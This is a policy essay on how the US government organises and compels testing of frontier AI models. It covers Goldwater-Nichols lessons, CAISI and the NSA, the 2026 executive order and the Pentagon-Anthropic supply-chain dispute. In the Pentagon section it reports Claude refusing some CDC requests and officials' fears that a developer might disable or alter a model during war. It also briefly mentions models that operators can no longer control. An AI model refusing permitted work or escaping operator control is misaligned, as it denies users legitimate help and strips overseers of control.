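Locher gave high grades to changes that a statute can make directly by setting who commands and who advises. He found much less progress where the services still had to agree on what to buy or the department had to manage itself better. In a doctoral dissertation, *Civilian Control, Good Advice and Service Management*, Handy (2005) similarly found that how much relations between civilians and the military improved depended heavily on whether they were dealing with personnel, operations or resources.

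Most of the praise comes from people who had a stake in the Act. Powell and Schwarzkopf held offices that it had strengthened. *The Goldwater-Nichols DOD Reorganization Act* (Quinn, 1999), a ten-year retrospective, includes chapters by Jones, Locher and Leighton Smith. Locher was also a witness when the Senate Armed Services Committee reviewed the law again. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 114-316* records his introduction as the person who had contributed most to the reforms, though to his credit he still gave them two D grades.

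Some of the critics had stakes as well. John Lehman, Reagan's secretary of the Navy, complained that the stronger Chairman narrowed the range of advice reaching political leaders, and he thought the Joint Staff was becoming more like the old German general staff. The historian Richard Kohn worried about civilian control of the military. Locher partly agreed, since the Joint Staff had become much more capable than the secretary's office, but he attributed this partly to the weakness of the civilians. In an early assessment, the Cato Institute expected only some short-term improvements, such as a clearer role for the Chairman. Mackubin Owens of the Naval War College was the most critical, calling the Act's contributions marginal.

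The Act's record on strategy is harder to defend. Wills (2016), in *The Effect of the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 on Naval Strategy, 1987–1994*, argues that it weakened the Navy's ability to develop global strategy, which matters when a threat extends beyond one commander's region. Wills (2024), in *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years; Has it Worked?*, observes that the favourable view of the 1990s has faded since the attacks of 11 September 2001. By 2016 Congress was asking why 15 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan had produced battlefield successes but few lasting political results. The Act cannot be blamed for all of this, but it did not give the country good strategy either.

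It also failed to keep the bureaucracy small. The Congressional Research Service notes complaints that the secretary's office and the defense agencies kept growing, and that compulsory joint postings may not give officers the right mix of experience. An officer who takes such a posting only to qualify for promotion may learn little from it. Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, wrote that even small decisions involved many organisations, and that he had to work outside the formal system to get mine-resistant vehicles to the troops.

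### Canada and India

Canada tried a more radical solution in 1968. It merged its army, navy and air force into a single service, the Canadian Armed Forces, with common ranks and a common green uniform. The loss of the old identities caused lasting resentment. The government brought back distinct uniforms in the 1980s and restored the names Royal Canadian Navy, Canadian Army and Royal Canadian Air Force in 2011, although the three are still legally one force. The American Act kept the services separate, with their own uniforms, names and traditions, but took away the admirals' right to run a separate war.

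India shows how long reform can take when a government waits for the services to agree. After the Kargil War with Pakistan in 1999, a review committee criticised coordination between the army and the air force and recommended a chief of defence staff. India created the post only in 2019. The next step is to merge 17 single-service commands into three theatre commands, one facing Pakistan, one facing China and one for the seas. Business Standard's *Where's the theatre-command plan headed?* (2026) describes a design similar to Goldwater-Nichols, in which theatre commanders would run operations and service chiefs would recruit, train and equip forces.

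The air force had the most to fear. General Bipin Rawat, the first chief of defence staff, called it a "support arm", which made airmen suspect that ground commanders would take control of their aircraft. His successor, General Anil Chauhan, moved more slowly and sought consensus. Reports suggest that, as a compromise, each of the three services will lead one theatre, with a deputy from a different service, and the designers dropped an earlier idea of rotating the commands every 18 months.

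On 23 October 2026 the defence secretary said that a blueprint was ready, but the cabinet committee had not yet given the required approval, according to Bhattacharjya's *'Political leadership' clear on theatre commands, says defence secretary*. In November the air chief said that everybody was on board and only a few details remained, according to Asianet Newsable's *CDS Affirms Integrated Theatre Commands are an Operational Imperative*. India may end up with commands that its services accept more readily than the American services accepted theirs, but the process will have taken 27 years. The new structure will still need a common doctrine, delegated authority and political backing, according to Business Standard.

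### What carries over to AI

People proposed extending the Act beyond the military long before frontier AI models existed. In 1996 General John Shalikashvili, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that operations in places such as Bosnia and Haiti had required strong links among the departments of Defense, State, Justice and Commerce. The Congressional Research Service describes a view that the Act was necessary but insufficient, because later missions also depended on civilian agencies with adequate training and money. CAISI is now part of Commerce and the NSA is part of Defense, so relations between them are the kind of problem Shalikashvili described. Whether the comparison also holds for companies depends on whether they meet several conditions that the services met.

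The military services all answered to the secretary of defense, who could give an order when the Army and Navy disagreed. Congress only had to make clear that nobody in the department had authority independent of him. Nobody has that kind of authority over both OpenAI and the NSA. The government agencies do all answer to the president, however, so a law or an executive order could make them follow one test plan and settle their disputes through a designated office. Such an office would have been useful in the 2026 dispute over export controls on Mythos and Fable.

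The services also depended on Congress for money, while frontier developers raise their own, so Congress has less leverage over Anthropic than it had over the Marine Corps. But even a common source of money did not make the services buy weapons jointly, as Locher's D for resources shows. The Act also created a separate budget proposal for activities of the combatant commands, which can include joint exercises and training. This smaller provision may be more useful here, because Congress could fund joint AI tests in the same way, so that they would not have to compete with an agency's other work for money.

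Officers usually spent their whole careers in the military, so a promotion rule could change what an ambitious captain wanted to do next. An engineer who dislikes a posting to a government laboratory, however, can join another company.

Like AI developers, the military services were bitter rivals. They fought over missions, budgets and, in the case of the Marines, survival. But a developer can lose customers to a rival by sharing what it knows, a risk the Navy did not face in sharing a radio frequency with the Air Force. A developer can also release a model abroad first if the rules at home become too slow, an option the services did not have.

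The two campaigns for a mandate also differ in their advocates' interests. Jones was about to retire when he asked Congress to act, and he did not head any of the services that would lose power. Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to comply with the compulsory testing he wants. He may be as sincere as Jones was, but his competitors can reasonably ask whether the rules would burden Anthropic less than other companies, so his support carries less weight with Congress than Jones's did.

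Several parts of the Act still apply despite these differences because they don't require a common employer or budget. The most promising replaces a veto with a right to dissent. A joint assessment of a model would probably now need the agreement of every agency that took part, and perhaps of the developer, which would weaken the wording as it did in the old Joint Chiefs. A law could instead make one official responsible for the assessment. The developer would lose its influence over the wording, but it and the other agencies could attach objections, which would go to the decision-maker at the same time as the report and could not delay it.

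The duty to report insufficient authority would apply just as easily to AI evaluators. An evaluator given only the public version of a model, or given access only two days before release, would have to report this promptly to a named superior, and perhaps to Congress. A legally required complaint would risk less of the company's goodwill than a voluntary one.

The military's separation between preparing forces and commanding them applies only partly to AI testing. The company's engineers could prepare the model, and an official could then take charge of the test, with the power to stop it. But a combatant commander keeps the forces after an exercise, whereas the official would return the model to the company, which decides when to sell it unless another law provides otherwise.

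The Act contains a small precedent for third-party evaluators. Congress ordered the secretary of defense, the service secretaries and the Chairman each to study the organisation of the secretary's office. It also required an outside contractor to study the same questions as the secretary, with full access to information and full cooperation from all department officials. Congress evidently did not expect insiders to give a complete account of themselves. But these officials worked for the government, whereas a company has trade secrets and legal rights that a Pentagon office lacks.

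The Act's exceptions for the NSA are a warning for any law that would make the agency a partner in testing AI. Congress exempted the NSA from the general rule on supervising defense agencies and from the limits on their staff. It applied the new readiness reviews and the requirement to join training exercises only to the NSA's support for combat, and the secretary of defense had to consult the head of the CIA about how these requirements would work. Congress was this cautious even though the NSA was already part of the defense department and its director answered to the secretary. It will probably be at least as cautious about requiring the NSA to share plans and secrets with a small office in the Commerce Department and several private companies.

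## Which government agency leads

The federal agencies that test and secure AI models all answer to the president, so he can put one of them in charge or place someone above them. Between November 2024 and October 2026, two administrations tried a taskforce, joint leadership by three departments, and a group reporting to the White House. None of these arrangements made one official responsible for the whole assessment of a model.

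### Four ways to organise joint work

| Structure | Who sets priorities | Who pays | Who settles disputes | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | The agency in charge | Mostly the lead, while helpers pay their own staff | The lead, until a partner appeals to the leader's office | The lead favours its own mission and the others do little |
| Interagency task force | The members, by agreement | Each member, for its own share | The members' superiors | Compromise is slow, or decision-makers ignore the result |
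| Joint centre with its own staff | The centre's director | The legislature, through a separate budget | The director, but only over the centre's own work | Agencies hold back good people and sensitive information |
| Coordinator in the leader's office | The coordinator, on the leader's behalf | The agencies | The leader | Agencies stop listening when the leader loses interest |

A lead agency works best when it is already responsible for most of the work, because its partners answer to their own leaders and one cabinet secretary can't give orders to another. For example, the lead agency can ask the NSA for analysts but can't make the NSA send good ones.

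An interagency task force avoids a dispute over which agency leads by putting none of them in charge. It is easy to set up and works well for exchanging methods. But when its members disagree, they either soften the text until everyone accepts it, as the Joint Chiefs did before 1986, or refer the question to superiors who have not followed the work.

A joint centre takes longer to build and costs more, but its staff work in one office under one director, so they don't have to negotiate every test. Some are permanent and others are on loan from agencies. The director has no say over what the agencies do with the centre's findings, and an agency may lend the staff it least wants to keep.

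A coordinator has hardly any staff or money but has access to the president, whose orders every agency follows. The United States has had a coordinator for cybersecurity since 2021, when Congress created the post of National Cyber Director to advise the president. Agencies cooperate with a coordinator as long as they believe the president will back the coordinator's decisions. Once they doubt that, they bypass the coordinator, and so do companies with friends in the White House.

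### The TRAINS taskforce

Joint testing in the United States began with TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, set up in November 2024 and chaired. The members included two parts of the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA, as well as ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. According to NIST, they planned to develop new tests and assess risks together, and to run red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The subjects ranged from nuclear and biological weapons to critical infrastructure.

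Each member lends the taskforce experts and equipment. This is sensible, since a nuclear laboratory can write questions about weapons design that most of CAISI's staff are probably not allowed to see. But NIST mentions no separate budget and no power for the chair to overrule a member. CAISI is one of the smallest members and has to persuade larger ones such as the Pentagon. Several more agencies have joined since 2024, which suggests they find the taskforce useful, although membership requires little of them.

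### The dispute of May and June 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in the major operating systems and web browsers. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, three groups within the administration then fought over how to respond. The Commerce Department wanted to keep arranging tests with companies through CAISI. Security officials wanted intelligence agencies to examine models before release, and aides close to the industry feared that any review would slow American companies.

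The White House had already intervened at CAISI in April, when it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. CAISI announced its three newest testing agreements on 5 May, and days later its staff were told, without explanation, to take the announcement off the NIST website. Two people told Transformer that the testing continued.

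The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop volunteering their models for testing and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. The National Cyber Director, whose job was to coordinate the agencies, had now taken a side in their dispute, and only Trump could settle it.

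Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, saying the order might make America lose its lead. His allies in Silicon Valley had lobbied against it, comparing it to Biden's order. The Next Web, citing a text that Axios obtained, says the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate and required companies to report on their most powerful systems. The order that Trump signed on 2 June does neither. However, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) finds the signed order nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. CAISI's mandate may therefore have been dropped from the draft before the cancelled ceremony, and the delay may have changed very little.

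Transformer reports that the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its test results in June. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser on 26 June about reports of an order to stop publishing, citing a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June. Budd welcomed the NSA's part in testing and asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together. He also wanted CAISI to publish as much as possible, partly because its public tests of DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

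### The executive order of 2 June

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly set up a review of advanced models. They must consult NIST (CAISI's parent agency), the National Cyber Director and the science adviser, but do not need their agreement.

The review starts with a classified set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches the threshold set by the agencies becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the defence department. NIST is not on this shorter list.

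A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government select these partners together. Agencies can therefore finish their tests well before the public gets the model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

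The order expressly rules out mandatory licences and preclearance but not export controls, and Wilson Sonsini considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for those controls. A company that voluntarily submits a model could therefore give the government a reason to restrict it. Developers have to take this risk seriously after what happened to Mythos and Fable.

Developers would find it hard to contest a designation. The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no deadline for the government's answer, and lets agencies share results with developers only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini concludes that the review will probably work as a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking that a civilian regulator would normally have to conduct.

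The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at it but could guide someone through making a pathogen would not reach the threshold, even if CAISI's biologists found the model alarming.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA first for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the framework under which companies disclose their models. It finds the agencies' proper roles in the technical work unclear. It also finds the funding unclear, because the order relies on existing budgets. For example, the Treasury must run a new clearinghouse for software flaws but had not specifically requested 2027 funds for it.

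Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centres and models. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing. The memorandum does not list the Commerce Department for this work.

### The framework finished in August

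The White House said the agencies met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, but outsiders know its contents mainly from press reports. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the framework covers proprietary models with the strongest cyber skills and leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is hard to justify. Review before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

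OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Congress apparently knew less than the companies did. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to ask which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

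After declaring the framework complete, the White House was still working out what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. CISA's uncertain position is surprising, since the June order had made it one of the three leaders. Transformer reported that CAISI could still expect a "crucial" role. The NSA's role seemed more certain. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency had taken a key part in the programme by late August, when its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating.

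### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which combines a task force with a coordinator. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, according to his post in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. His three vice-chairs are also from outside the Commerce Department: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

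*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Hindustan Times also names Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, and lists former AI czar David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

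Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton can settle a dispute between departments only as long as they expect Trump to agree with him. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

The task force held its first meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter gives it 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The deadline would fall on 12 February 2027 if the count began on 15 October.

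CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, which will work on how companies notify the government of incidents. Kupor leads the committee on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, share a working group on carrying out the White House accord. Sacks will lead a study of risks, probably the same one the task force commissioned from the president's science advisers, since he sits on their council. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

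By early December the Force had a charter, committees and a commissioned study, but it had not published any findings. Some departments had begun making arrangements to work with it. The Justice Department, for example, announced its own task force on 5 November to serve as the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

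The most useful joint documents of the autumn came from the agencies themselves. CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling AI incidents on 16 October, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Force had first met only the day before, so the agencies must have done most of the work without it. On 2 December the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a statement on new AI discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. They had examined the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies can evidently write documents together when the question is narrow and nobody's authority is at stake, but deciding whether a company may release a model is harder.

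CAISI's position became less clear during these weeks. The head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director, and its officials had a new reporting line to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some observers thought the new reporting line could bring CAISI more attention and money, but critics feared that the White House would tone down findings to suit the technology industry.

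### Two comparisons: Britain and counterterrorism

Britain's AI evaluator, UK AISI, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and the public on cyberattacks, is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. The two work as partners, and neither is in charge of the other.

Transformer finds that UK AISI has more influence within its own government than CAISI has, and attributes this partly to its leaders' links with other parts of government. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director from September 2025 had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. A civilian body can thus learn what an intelligence agency needs without being part of one. UK AISI also has far more money than CAISI and more than three times its staff. The safety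 documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. Money may explain as much of this as good organisation does. Personal links also disappear when people change jobs, and they did not prevent the loss of access to American models in September 2026.

The United States chose a joint centre for counterterrorism. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the CIA, the FBI and other agencies had each held information about the plot but had not combined it. President Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order in August 2004, and Congress wrote it into law that December. Analysts on loan from several agencies work there beside permanent staff and can search the files of many agencies. The director answers to the Director of National Intelligence for analysis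 and to the president for planning joint operations. But Congress prohibited the director from commanding those operations, so the agencies kept control of their own people in the field.

On 25 December 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before, and intelligence agencies held other clues. Nobody connected them in time, even though the agencies shared files and an office at the National Counterterrorism Center. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the centre did not regard itself as the only agency responsible for piecing such threats together, although it was created for that purpose.

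A counterterrorism centre also has an easier task than an AI testing centre would, because its analysts mostly combine information the government already holds. An AI centre would need models that belong to companies, which might not want an intelligence agency to have them.

### Civilian or intelligence leadership

Intelligence agencies are better suited to lead tests of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA already has secure computers and staff with clearances, and it can write a test without asking another agency for classified information. The White House might also listen more closely to a warning from the NSA director than it listened to CAISI when deciding about Mythos.

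The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. It would therefore want to use a model that finds thousands of unknown flaws as well as contain it, and outsiders could not tell which aim had shaped its advice. Anthropic could also reasonably doubt that the NSA would judge its next model impartially. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models.

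The Commerce Department predicted that companies would avoid an intelligence-led review. That has not clearly happened, since three leading developers helped shape the framework, but while the NSA does not name the participants, outsiders cannot count the companies that stayed away. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues in the Associated Press report that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

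A civilian evaluator can publish its results, work openly with university researchers, and study dangers that have little to do with espionage, such as a model that its operators can no longer control. But the Commerce Department is an awkward place for this work because its main purpose is to promote economic growth, and a bad test result may delay a profitable product. CAISI's civilian status also didn't protect it from politics, as Burns's removal and the halt to publication show.

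Dividing the work by task is probably better than giving all of it to either side. The NSA could write and run the classified cyber tests, as the June order provides. CAISI could test for other dangers and combine all the results in a single assessment, but not with its present size and status. A White House official would still have to settle disputes over access and delay.

### Proposals to write CAISI into law

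No statute defines CAISI's responsibilities, so an administration can change them with a memo. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June 2026, would put CAISI's existing functions into law. The bill would also allow it $20 million a year, the most that House rules permitted. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, including half of a two-year loan. According to Transformer, the bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more powers. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not oblige anyone to act on its findings.

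A larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. CAISI would also license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wrote the draft with Trahan, but a provision overriding state laws put off most Democrats. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department. The Energy Department has the strongest practical case, since it already runs secure laboratories and has supercomputing agreements with AI companies.

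The most ambitious plan is an older one, from 2025. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed an enlarged "CAISI+" within Commerce, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Its director would by law be the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could also put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. The role resembles the one the Goldwater-Nichols Act gave the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and it would address CAISI's lack of influence over decisions such as the one on Mythos.

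CAISI+ would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Much of the difficulty is building a computer system secure enough to hold a frontier model's weights. The system could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but it would have to withstand attacks by foreign states. The Federation warns that without it, the centre could not safely host the models it most needed to examine.

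Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

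## What the law can and cannot compel a company to do

Whichever agency leads the testing of AI models needs a way to deal with a company that refuses to take part. CAISI has none, because no statute gives it power over companies. Other parts of the government have such powers, but Congress designed them for steel mills, sensitive exports, federal purchasing and dishonest traders. In 2026 officials used or threatened to use several of these powers against Anthropic.

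| Power | Legal basis | What the government can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders and allocation | Defense Production Act, Title I | Faster service, or a contract the company did not want | Doubtful for products the company does not supply |
| Demands for information | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Reports, records, testimony, inspections | Must serve the purposes of the Act |
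| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A halt to foreign access | Can forbid, but cannot order help |
| Procurement | Contract terms and supply-chain statutes | Terms of use, or a supplier's removal | Weak against a company that will give up the business |
| Subpoenas and similar orders | Each agency's own statute | Documents, testimony, written answers | Only what the company already knows |

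### The Defense Production Act and subpoenas

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Under Title I, the president can make a company fill a defence order before its other orders, which the government regularly does, even for software. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Courts have hardly tested these broader powers, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

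It is unclear whether the president can demand a product that a company does not normally supply. Some federal agencies think the president can, but the Act does not clearly say so, and a Commerce Department regulation normally lets companies reject such orders. The same doubt would affect an order to provide a model for testing. Priority access to the public version would be easier to require because that version is an existing product, but nobody can buy an unreleased model or one without safeguards. The government could reply that developers already give both to CAISI, so a company's voluntary cooperation might weaken its defence against a compulsory order.

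An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend. Rozenshtein compares it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge refused one of those requests, but the FBI was relying on a weaker statute than the Defense Production Act. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, says the government has never used that Act to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service, according to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

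Title VII is closer to what a government evaluator needs. It lets the president demand reports and records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises. President Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting order, which covered model weights and the results of companies' own tests. He did not send officials to run new tests, and the reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order.

The Act is also an unreliable basis for a permanent testing regime, because Congress renews most of it for limited periods. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a bill would extend it by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The government can use Title I after that date only if Congress has renewed it, and Congress has let the Act lapse before, in October and November 2025. The power to demand information lasts two years longer than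 the rest. A power to requisition property, which might have covered a model's weights, expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

One section of the Defense Production Act, which never expires, lets the government and companies work together on national defence through voluntary agreements, but it cannot compel a company to join one. Trump used the section in June 2026 for munitions manufacturers. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said at a think tank event that he had been working on such an agreement since about September and wanted the companies' best advice, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

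Many agencies can issue subpoenas for documents or testimony. The Federal Trade Commission can also order a company to write answers to specific questions, even when it does not suspect an offence. In January 2024 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies about their AI partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. Courts usually enforce these demands. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the agency must have authority for its inquiry, make a reasonably definite demand, and have reason to think the information is relevant. But a subpoena cannot make engineers prepare a model for a new test. An inquiry that takes a year would also finish too late to inform decisions about a model due for release next month.

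### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending technology abroad or sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a company has few quick ways to contest them.

On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order even covered the company's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. The controls lasted 18 days.

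Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services might misuse the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that he lifted the controls after the company added safeguards. Anthropic denied that the technique behind the order was dangerous. It said that rival models could do the same and that the government had shown it almost no evidence, according to Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026).

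The government gained stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's close attention for two weeks. It is hard to tell how much safer this made the models because most of the evidence is still secret. The controls also did not reliably keep the technology in the United States. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has said the Chinese company Moonshot AI used Fable's outputs to develop its Kimi K3 model.

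The working relationship continued, as shown by Anthropic giving American organisations early access to Mythos 5.1 in September. OpenAI also complied when the government asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at first. A request is harder to refuse when the official making it has just taken a competitor's product off the market. But the ban also gives developers a reason to tell testers less, because a finding they volunteer could become grounds for another ban.

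### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government may choose its suppliers and put conditions in its contracts. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, which had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, gave up most of its restrictions on military use of its Claude models but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

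Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February and gave it three days to drop both. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. On 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal papers followed on 3 March.

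The Pentagon believed that Anthropic, a private company, wanted a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Government lawyers also noted that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argues that a company can decline the government's business but creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses.

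Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also said it could not see, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to solve the problem.

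Two courts reached different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government's supply chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The statute before her, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology and that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the mistake if anyone had asked, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

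On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive and deliberately subversive acts, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology industry association CCIA.

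The judges also disagreed about the facts. The appeals court found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. This is hard to accept because the Pentagon's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

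The Pentagon never got Claude without the two restrictions. It gained the right to remove the product from its systems and from its contractors' military work, and other suppliers now know what may happen if they refuse. The damage to cooperation was wide but uneven. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been testing Claude for nuclear risks, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. But the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and by April the NSA was reportedly using Mythos.

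Two details of the case matter for testing. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the California court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. In Washington, the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A company lawyer who reads that ruling may well advise engineers to explain less about how their safeguards work.

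### Constitutional limits on a duty to hand over a model

Congress could replace these borrowed powers with a law that required developers to submit models for testing. The Constitution would probably allow such a law, but would affect how the government arranged the tests and what it could do with the models.

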